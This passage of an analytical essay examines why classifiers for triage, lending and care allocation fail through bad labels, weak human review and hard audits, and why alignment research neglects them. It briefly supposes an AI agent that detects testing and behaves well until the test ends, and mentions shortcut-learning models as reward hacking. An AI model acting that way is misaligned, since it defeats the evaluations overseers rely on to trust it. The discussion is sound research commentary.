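| Nothing | 80 | 68 | 344 | 4 |
| Fewer emergencies | 20 | 17 | 311 | 1 |
| More missed emergencies | 80 | 35 | 311 | 13 |

A nurse would take about ten hours to read a random sample of 200 messages. The sample has to be random because a nurse who reads only the messages that look worrying will learn little about emergencies in messages that seem routine.

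A system can also hold back its least confident individual predictions. Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, added rules to an encoder that sorts orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi. The rules sent a note to a person if the model's confidence was low, if the symptoms did not fit the predicted category, or if the note mixed scripts in an unusual way. Accuracy was 71.5% on all the notes and 84.4% on the 72.3% that passed. The model classified only about 38% of the held-back notes correctly, so the rules were good at identifying its errors. Some of the paper's comparison models have AUCs below chance alongside respectable F1 scores, which suggests an error, so the figures need checking. Rules like these also cannot catch a confident mistake, such as a 2019 model's low score for a lost sense of smell.

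If the sample of unflagged messages contains one urgent message, the clinic can keep the classifier and scale its scores down for the lower prevalence. If it contains thirteen, nurses should go back to reading every message until the developers have labelled recent messages and retrained the model.

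## Why human review and audits often miss these failures

When a clinic or lender can't fully trust a classifier's scores, it usually has a person check them. Many laws require this check even when the scores seem reliable. But a person can correct a score only under certain conditions, which employers often fail to provide.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a nurse at the invented clinic checks the classifier's decisions. She needs enough time to read the message and look at the patient's record. She also needs information that the classifier lacked or misread, such as a phone call the patient made yesterday. Without it, she can only guess whether the score is wrong. If she disagrees with the score, she needs the authority to move the message without risking a reprimand. She also has to learn what happened to the patient afterwards to tell her good corrections from her bad ones.

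Feedback is usually the hardest of these to provide. If the nurse moves a message up the queue, a colleague calls the patient and soon finds out whether it was urgent, but if she leaves it at the bottom, nobody may ever find out. If the clinic asks her to check only flagged messages, she will never see the 12 urgent ones the classifier didn't flag.

Even a conscientious reviewer can add errors. Suppose the classifier gets 90 of 100 decisions right. A nurse who reverses 6 of the 10 wrong decisions, but also 9 of the 90 right ones, leaves 13 errors instead of 10. If e is the share of decisions that are wrong, c the share of wrong decisions she reverses and f the share of right decisions she reverses, review reduces errors only if

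ce > f(1 − e).

In this example, f has to stay below 6.7%. If the classifier were wrong only 2% of the time, f would have to stay below about 1.2%, so review becomes harder to do well as the classifier improves. The formula weights all errors equally. A clinic that worries more about missed emergencies than false alarms could accept more mistaken reversals, as long as they move messages up the queue.

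### When people follow bad scores

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully. It leads to errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians would notice that a model relied on a shortcut. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. Without a model's help, the clinicians diagnosed with 73.0% accuracy. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia because a patient was over 80, lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations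 of the biased predictions recovered only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

Experience makes reviewers less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion, but it doesn't fully protect them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

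Neither experiment involved text classifiers or put real patients at risk, and a nurse can reread a message more easily than a non-specialist can reinterpret an X-ray. But people also defer to automated systems outside experiments. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study of London police using live facial recognition, in which officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

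People can also reject good advice from algorithms, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and in several places they have treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. The doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study neither followed the cost-based scores blindly nor rejected them, but they corrected the scores only slightly, if at all.

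### Staff who caught bad scores

The best-known evidence in favour of human review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, a tool there has scored calls about possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. It used administrative records, not the text of the call, to predict whether a child would be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool marked an investigation as "mandatory", but staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

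A technical fault then created a natural experiment. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. The data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding calls where staff had no discretion.

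Staff used the tool but did not always follow it. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool was introduced, but the share of the highest-risk calls they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They investigated 66% of all calls that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of the calls it marked that way by mistake.

They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. When an investigation should have been mandatory, they were about as likely to investigate even if the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

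Investigations suggest that these were good decisions. Among investigated families in the same range of displayed scores, more than half of those whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. This outcome also depended on a social worker's judgement, but it is better evidence than agreement with the corrected score alone.

The conditions for human review were unusually favourable. Staff could hear the allegation and look up the correct records, and they had done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that people hired later might not do as well. Staff evidently corrected many individual cases without finding the fault they shared. The researchers suggest that showing staff the tool's inputs might have revealed the fault, but might also have discouraged them from checking the original records.

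The fault was also easier to correct than a bad label would be, because staff had accurate information about a family's history where the tool had zeros. If the county had removed some children from their homes for poor reasons, even the correctly calculated score would have reflected those decisions, so comparing against it could not have revealed the problem. The study is therefore a good reason to let staff who use text classifiers read the original message and the patient's record, but it gives little reason to expect them to notice that a classifier was trained to predict the wrong thing.

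### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can make harmful algorithms more acceptable without making them safer. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

He assumes that restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid, because an agency can add a person who approves whatever the system recommends. This is convincing as a reading of the rules. Some guidance suggests that regulators check how often reviewers disagree with the system. But a target for disagreement would encourage arbitrary reversals, which can leave more errors than no review at all, as the formula above implies.

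His central premise is that people can't reliably provide the protection these rules promise, even when they have real discretion. Besides the evidence on automation bias and bad overrides, he cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

Allegheny County is the obvious counterexample, as Green acknowledges. Overrides that reduce predictive accuracy are also not necessarily bad. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that hotline staff had to consider more than risk, so ignoring a correct score could be the right decision. That does not justify overrides that treat defendants differently by race. Overall, the evidence supports Green's claim that nobody should assume review works, but not the stronger claim that it can't work.

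Green also argues that oversight rules give the public false confidence and shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The case illustrates how managers can escape blame, but he does not measure how often oversight rules lead agencies to adopt tools they would otherwise reject.

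He concludes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it, with evidence that any planned human review works, and then obtain public approval. An agency that would not trust the algorithm without a reviewer should not rely on an untested reviewer to make it acceptable. Private lenders and insurers have no equivalent of a public vote, but regulators could still require the same evidence from them.

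### The lawsuits over care denials

UnitedHealth, which also owns Optum, is defending a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The case concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide Medicare coverage. Payerchin reported in November 2023 that the class action could involve thousands of people in 21 states (*UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*).

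The algorithm compares each patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry. The lead plaintiff in the lawsuit is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for almost a year of care until he died.

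| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth used nH Predict to end patients' coverage early | Complaint | Alleged; the company says the tool does not make coverage decisions |
| About 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed | Complaint | Alleged |
| In 2023, naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the tool, wanted staff to keep stays within 1% of its estimates | Internal documents, as Potter describes them | Reported, but not a court finding |
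| The families may sue for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith | Federal court ruling, February 2025 | Decided; other claims dismissed |

In 2025 the court let part of the case continue without deciding whether the allegations were true. The plaintiffs have since forced UnitedHealth to turn over internal information. When Potter wrote in late September 2026, nearly three years after the families sued, the company was still defending the case and no court had found it liable.

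If the report about the 1% target is accurate, staff risked discipline for missing the target, so they lacked the authority that useful review requires. Even with plenty of time and medical knowledge, they might have been unable to correct the estimates. A separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna concerns the time doctors spent on review. It alleges that a system called PxDx let them deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Humana also faces a class action over its use of nH Predict.

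The "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict is misleading because it covers only denials that patients appealed. Suppose an insurer denies care to 100,000 patients and, as the complaint alleges, 0.2% appeal and 90% of those win, so 180 denials are reversed and 20 are upheld. If all the appeals were decided correctly, the error rate for all denials could still be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, because nobody reviewed the other 99,800. The 90% figure can't be applied to those denials, because patients who appeal, like users who appeal moderation decisions, are not a random sample.

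Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the decisions appealed, or about a tenth of all denials. Some reversals may have been due to new paperwork rather than a mistake in the original decision, but reversals were common enough to justify reviewing a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

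The algorithm's label could also be flawed. The length of earlier patients' rehabilitation stays depended partly on how long insurers paid. If insurers often stopped paying too early, a model that predicted past stays perfectly would underestimate how much care people need, and a reviewer who compared its estimates with past stays would find nothing wrong.

### Why outside audits are difficult

To repeat Obermeyer and colleagues' audit elsewhere, an outsider would need each person's score, the label used in training, a measure of need that does not depend on that label, and each person's group membership. The developer usually has the scores and labels, the hospital or lender may have the measure of need, and sometimes nobody has recorded group membership. Contracts and privacy law make it hard to combine these data.

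Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their models secret. Researchers at Michigan could test Epic's sepsis tool because their hospital used it and held the patients' records, but by then hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. An auditor who can only submit text and receive scores can still run a correspondence experiment, which may show that changing "he" to "she" affects the score, but not that the model was trained on the wrong outcome.

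Even full access to a lender's model would not supply the missing repayment outcomes of the applicants it refused.

Openness can also hurt an organisation's reputation. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that faults like the one in Allegheny County are common, but that organisations rarely disclose them. The county's disclosure made their study possible, and Jigsaw's openness about Perspective gave critics more to examine.

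Complaints are a poor substitute for audits because many people never learn that they were scored. A bank customer whose credit limit stays the same may not know that the bank used a model to decide whether to raise it. People who don't know about a score can't ask for a human to review it, and a regulator that waits for complaints won't hear from them.

Rules that require developers to look for bias are not enough on their own. Ceccon and colleagues observe that recent regulation leaves developers to work out what an adequate check involves. A developer could therefore count the women in the training data, which is easy, but never check whether the labels undervalue them. Ceccon and colleagues' experiments suggest that checking the labels is more important.

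### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this restriction to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described the method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that lenders made the actual decisions.

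The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. This partly answers Green's objection, because a credit agency can't avoid the law just because a loan officer who nearly always follows the score makes the final decision. The ruling does not ban credit scoring. The law allows automated decisions in some circumstances, including with explicit consent, but people then have rights, such as the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the result.

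In February 2025, the same court ruled in a case about an Austrian credit check that people are entitled to a comprehensible explanation of how a system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, but most of those duties do not yet apply. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, includes systems for:

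- judging people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance
- prioritising emergency calls and triaging emergency patients

Content moderation is not on the list. A classifier for a clinic's ordinary inbox may not count as emergency triage, and a private health insurer's tool for deciding claims does not clearly fit the wording on risk and pricing. Another entry covers public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for services, including healthcare. As an example, the European Commission says that a system that only identifies people in need of preventive care falls outside this entry, while one that evaluates their eligibility falls inside it. The American care-management tool could have fallen on both sides of that distinction, since it selected some patients automatically and only prompted doctors about others.

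These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, from 2 August 2028. By October 2026, only one of the standards had appeared, according to an updated timeline in the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

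Once the Act's duties apply, developers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and organisations will have to assign reviewers with suitable training and authority. The Act mentions automation bias. For many of these systems, organisations will also have to tell people that the system is being used to make decisions about them, which would address one of the main obstacles to complaints. But the Act does not expressly require anyone to tell reviewers whether their past corrections were right.

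Many existing systems will be exempt from these duties for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market. Under the Act, most of them become subject to the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly.

One change in the amendment could help auditors sooner. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. A hospital could therefore use such data to check a vendor's model for bias, subject to strict safeguards.

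### American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, usually within 30 days of a completed application. This requirement applies even when the lender uses a complicated model. A lender that uses embeddings must translate them into reasons a person can understand, which is difficult because the individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

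Even an accurate notice may not reveal a misaligned model. The invented lender could truthfully tell a freelancer that it refused her credit because her income was irregular. She would learn what lowered her score, but not that the model greatly overestimates the risk of lending to people like her. A customer who never asked for a higher credit limit would normally get no notice that a model had decided against offering one.

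Federal protection against discriminatory effects has weakened. Disparate impact is a legal theory that applies when a policy disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate business justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The theory is well suited to biased labels because a lender can train a model on them without knowing they are biased. The regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had recognised disparate impact since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

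In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, effective 21 July (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

The rule may not survive. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued to overturn it on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Rouzer's account comes from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm with no stated role in the case, also considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation, in *CFPB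 Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Intentional discrimination remains illegal under the new rule, and the duty to explain refusals remains in place.

In healthcare, a federal rule issued in May 2024 prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". From May 2025, it requires hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. These organisations might overlook a text encoder because it has no separate input for race, even though models can often infer race from nursing notes. Enforcement is also uncertain, because an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their regulations and enforcement.

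Medicare has a more direct rule for tools like nH Predict. In February 2024, its administrators told private insurers that they could use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient would need care, but could not end coverage based on that prediction alone. Insurers must consider the individual patient's condition. It is hard to tell from a denial letter whether a reviewer did so, which is one reason the plaintiffs' access to UnitedHealth's internal records matters.

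### Designs with better evidence

A simple improvement is to ask reviewers for a preliminary decision before they see the score. Green cites two studies in which this kind of prompt improved decisions made with an algorithm's help. Asking first takes more time, but it creates a record of what reviewers would have decided on their own, which auditors can compare with the scores.

Organisations can also test a classifier in a silent trial, in which it scores new cases as they arrive but staff don't see the results. The scores can't influence treatment, so they can't change the outcomes used to judge them. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images to detect blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial. The researchers found differences in patients' ages, the affected side and the image format.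 After they corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of cases.

A silent trial can also expose a bad label if clinicians review the cases, as they did after NYUTron's live test. But a silent trial can't show whether staff will use the scores well. A clinic could test this safely by giving nurses old messages with known outcomes, attaching wrong scores to some of them, and measuring how often the nurses reverse right decisions and how often they reverse wrong ones. If the results fail the inequality above, the clinic should change the review process before relying on it.

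The classifier can also decide some cases and defer the rest to people. Let m be the probability that the classifier is wrong about a case, h the probability that a person is wrong, and k the cost of the person's time as a fraction of the cost of an error. Deferring makes sense if h + k < m. Suppose the classifier has a 30% chance of being wrong about each of two messages. One uses slang that a nurse understands, so her chance of error is 5%. The other is so vague that she also has a 30% chance of being wrong. Sending her the first message is worthwhile, but the clinic would do better to ask the patient for more information about the second.

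De-Arteaga and colleagues describe early research on deferral, including a model that accounted for both its own accuracy and the human's, and a method for medical diagnosis that was more accurate than either doctors or the model alone. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) have since tested a similar design in a trial. They randomly assigned 80,033 Swedish women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which software sent only the highest-risk scans to two radiologists and the others to one.

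Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the software-supported group and 5.1 in the other group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the software. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the improvement may not have come from the allocation of readings. A person still looked at every scan, so the result is less reassuring for a clinic that wants to leave most messages unread.

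Deferral also works only if the classifier is uncertain when it is wrong. NYUTron gave its highest scores mostly to patients who were already due to return, so a rule that deferred only uncertain cases would not have sent those predictions to a reviewer. Reviewers would have checked the uncertain cases carefully and still missed the problem with the label.

Staff time also limits how many cases a classifier can defer to people. Ali and colleagues' rules held back 27.7% of orthopaedic notes for a person to read. At that rate, the invented clinic would send 277 of its 1,000 messages to nurses, who would need almost 14 hours to read them. With only ten nurse-hours available, 77 messages would go unread, and nobody would have time to check a random sample of the messages the classifier had handled alone.

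## Why these systems get less alignment attention than chatbots

Most of the evidence so far comes from medical researchers, economists and fairness researchers, few of whom would call their subject alignment. Researchers who do mostly study chatbots and the agents built on the same models. The gap in attention looks larger or smaller depending on what counts as alignment research, so the counts need to be checked before the gap is explained.

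### Counting the papers

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) described AI safety and fair machine learning as overlapping fields that rarely engaged with each other. Roytburg and Miller measured this divide in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard papers whose main topic was neither. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

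They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of these collaborations, 83.1% were between authors on the same side of the divide, compared with roughly half expected from random pairing.

The separation is real but less complete than that figure suggests. About 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network matched keywords from both lists, and the study's percentages are consistent with each other only if it left these people out or assigned each of them to one side. Chains of up to five collaborations connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% expected if the labels were random and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields, which the study emphasises, but random labels would give 86.4%, so this result is weak evidence about the divide.

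Roytburg and Miller did not count papers on chatbots and classifiers separately. They listed "reward hacking" and "distributional shift" under safety, and "content moderation" and "AI in healthcare" under ethics. A paper on a triage model that learned the wrong thing could be counted as safety or ethics, depending on the terms it used.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked more closely at what researchers study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by authors at five AI companies and six American universities. Keywords and an OpenAI model identified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The researchers also searched the whole collection for areas where mistakes are costly, and credited each institution according to its share of a paper's authors:

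| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Medical | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |

Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, but the database is a collection of papers on generative AI, so it cannot show whether classifiers get less attention than chatbots. It probably contains some work on encoders, because the search terms included "BERT" and "transformer". The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician" and would miss a paper that mentioned only patients. Epic, Nubank and Revolut were not among the eleven institutions.

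The newest count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, November 2026), used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics research stayed between 5% and 7%. The ethics papers included 883 on fairness in allocation. The largest safety topic, interpretability (working out what a model's internal numbers represent), had 761 papers, and scheming and deception had 14. Silva defined safety as work on "highly capable systems" and put the reliability of narrower models in a separate class, so a paper on a triage classifier was very unlikely to count as safety research, regardless of its findings.

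### The same failures under other names

These counts support the view that researchers study allocation failures heavily but call them unfairness, invalid measurement or poor clinical performance rather than misalignment. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) describes fairness research as focused on how predictive systems distribute resources and opportunities. Its best-known tools for such systems are formal criteria such as demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups, and equalized odds, which requires equal error rates. Fairness research has paid less attention to how AI portrays people, so it came to chatbots later.

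Surveys of AI safety can also miss clinical research because of how they select papers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers found by November 2023. One of the four main clusters concerned supervised learning, mostly classification, and the most common risk was noisy or unusual data. But the review excluded papers whose contribution was specific to one application. That rule could exclude a hospital's test of a sepsis model but keep a general paper on noisy labels.

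Alignment researchers pay these systems less attention, but the systems are still studied. This is clearest where a model treats groups differently, as the cost-based care tool did, and less clear where a model predicts the wrong thing for everyone. NYUTron's high scores for planned readmissions may not have disadvantaged any group, and an ordinary clinical validation would have counted those predictions as correct. Silva's classification has 20 ethics topics and 19 safety topics, none of which is whether a model predicts the right outcome.

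Fairness researchers also seldom study systems in use. Only 4.8% of the ethics papers in Silva's count drew on deployed systems and 4.9% on audits. For safety papers, the figures were 0.8% and 0.4%.

### A list of problems that fits both

The division was not inevitable. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out an agenda that much of the field later followed, and framed it for classifiers as well as agents. Their running example was a cleaning robot, but each of their five problems has a counterpart in the systems described above:

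| Problem | Cleaning robot | Allocation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because its objective ignores vases | A lender's loss function ignores the harm to a good borrower it refuses |
| Reward hacking | Covers a mess so that it cannot detect it | A sepsis model scores well by picking up doctors' orders |
| Scalable oversight | Cannot ask about every object before throwing it out | Physicians cannot judge whether every readmission was preventable |
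| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet | A lender approves some risky applicants to learn whether they repay |
| Distributional shift | Uses factory cleaning methods in an office | A readmission model fails on a hospital's later notes |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) includes the example of a classifier that makes a wrong medical diagnosis so confidently that nobody checks it. But Amodei and colleagues expected safety problems to grow as agents became more autonomous, and wrote that systems which only make recommendations usually have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". They supported work on fairness but treated it as a separate subject.

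Later agendas drew similar boundaries. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) strongly supports fairness research but leaves it out "for purposes of scope". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) acknowledges that it neglects many social issues, though it expects present-day versions of its problems to be a good basis for collaboration. Neither passage argues that biased or badly aimed classifiers are unimportant. But researchers with separate agendas can easily end up with separate conferences and collaborators, and the original reason for the boundary then matters less.

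### A classifier has no goals

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety research to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about a superhuman system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. If that is the central problem, there is a reasonable argument that alignment researchers should leave classifiers to others and work on systems that ordinary testing cannot handle. An agent that can tell when it is being tested might behave well until the test ends, so good results do not prove that it is safe. A classifier with fixed weights gives the same message the same score in a test and in the clinic, so ordinary testing should find its faults.

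The claim about ordinary testing is the weak step, because such testing works only if the test contains the right answers. In the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, testing against the available labels would have favoured the more biased models, without any deception by the models. Fixed weights make a classifier easier to correct, because it cannot resist being retrained with a better label, but the hospital using it must first discover that it needs one.

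The argument also depends on a person being able to step in, but many of these systems act by themselves. The care-management tool automatically enrolled patients who scored above a threshold, and most of TikTok's removals involve no human review. Even where someone checks the score, the evidence on human review gives little reason to assume they will catch a bad score.

Published safety research focuses less on deception than this explanation would predict. Silva found that only 14 of 2,182 safety papers were about scheming and deception, and only 2 were about controlling untrusted systems. The count leaves out preprints and company reports, where much of this work appears, and some interpretability research may be intended to detect deception. Even so, a lot of alignment research is about ordinary chatbot failures that require no hidden goals, so classifiers' lack of goals cannot be the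 only reason researchers pass over them.

### Limited harms and catastrophic ones

The argument from severity has prominent defenders. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Rolling Stone that AI replacing humans as the most intelligent beings was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that other issues will stop mattering once everyone is extinct. Silva quotes both to criticise them.

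The argument for giving these classifiers less attention has three premises. The first, that advanced AI might kill everyone or permanently take control from people, is disputed. The second, that even a bad lending or triage model cannot do either, is plausible. The third, that researchers should work where the expected harm is greatest, needs a correction, because a researcher should compare how much harm their own work can prevent, not how large each problem is.

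Suppose that a year of one person's research reduces the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves eight lives on average. If the reduction is one in 10 million, it saves 800. Correcting the label in a widely used triage system might save eight lives, but probably not 800. Which work saves more lives therefore depends on how much the research reduces the chance of extinction, and nobody knows how to measure that. Counting future generations would make the case for extinction research much stronger, while a real chance that the research makes things worse would weaken it.

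An article in The Conversation compares the case for prioritizing catastrophic AI risk to Pascal's wager, in which the mere possibility of heaven and hell outweighs everything else. The criticism applies to people who rely on a tiny probability of catastrophe, but many people who worry about advanced AI think the probability is substantial. The article's more practical point is that existing harms such as bias are concrete and can be addressed now.

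Silva argues that the fields are divided by whose harm is at stake, and doubts that severity explains the division. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety, even though some of the others dealt with toxicity filters and alignment training that worked badly for speakers of African American English. This is good evidence that the fields are separate, but weaker evidence about researchers' motives, because a researcher who cared only about extinction would produce the same pattern.

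A researcher can reasonably choose to work on advanced agents because the potential harms are severe. But like the argument about goals, severity is a weak explanation of what the whole field works on. Only 28 of Silva's safety papers were about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

### Companies that sell chatbots

AI companies employ many alignment researchers, who naturally study the products their employers sell. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities in their study. The companies concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives and an "ideology" of existential risk.

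Universities devote a somewhat larger share of their papers to medicine and finance than companies do. Medicine accounted for 1.5% of the universities' papers and 0.6% of the companies', and finance for 1.0% and 0.6%. The gap would presumably be much larger if company incentives were the whole explanation. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) suggest that it is so small partly because academics follow the lead of industry, which has the money, computers and staff. The concentration of research is well documented, but they acknowledge that their explanations rest heavily on their own perception.

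There are also exceptions among companies and funders. Google's Jigsaw spent years studying the biases of its own toxicity classifier. A researcher at Anthropic co-wrote the hiring study described below. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research, paid for a study of racial bias in models that read clinical notes.

### Systems that outsiders cannot reach

Anyone can open an account with a chatbot and try to make it misbehave, but outsiders can't submit made-up symptoms to a hospital's private classifier to see how it scores them, and a useful audit would need many such scores.

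The difference in access is smaller than it seems. Strauss and colleagues complain that AI companies also withhold records of how people use their chatbots. An outsider can test what a chatbot might say but cannot easily find out what it has said to most users.

Restricted data can also make the systems themselves worse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) describes a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Because privacy law blocked access to patients' records, the system relied on official guidelines and published studies. Its advice was often too general, and it could not adapt when evidence from only a few patients on a new drug changed how some lung cancers were treated. When the programme ended, no physician had trusted the system enough to use it on real patients.

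Lack of access to closed systems probably affects which questions about allocation researchers study more than whether they study allocation at all. Fairness researchers face the same barriers and have still written hundreds of papers on the subject, mostly without data from deployed systems, so alignment researchers could have done the same.

### Visible failures and existing regulators

Chatbot failures are easier to show to other people, because a user can post a screenshot of a shocking answer, while a patient left waiting for four hours has no similar evidence to share. Raji and Dobbe contrast visible disasters, such as fatal crashes of self-driving cars, with failures that are "much more subtle and pernicious". Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that researchers favour risks that are easy to identify in text, partly because progress on them is easier to publish. Consistent with this, they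 found that discrimination and hate speech were among the most studied risks in papers on generative AI.

Nobody has tested whether chatbots get more alignment attention because their failures are more visible. A toxic sentence is easy to notice, but it is also easy to collect, cheap to label and bad for business, and any of these could attract researchers. Visibility may matter more for public pressure than for research. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes generative models as dominating public debate about regulation and accountability.

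Alignment researchers may assume that others are responsible for classifiers in medicine and finance, because both fields already have regulators, professional standards and their own journals. This is the most speculative of the explanations. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that aviation and medicine had safety traditions long before AI, which makes this assumption plausible, but they do not claim that it caused the gap in attention.

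Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that regulation has the opposite effect, because companies prioritize risks that could get them fined or banned. Both could be true if regulation makes a bank study its own credit model but leads outside researchers to assume the problem is covered. That assumption is worth checking, since hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model before outsiders published evidence that it worked poorly.

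### Alignment methods tried on classifiers

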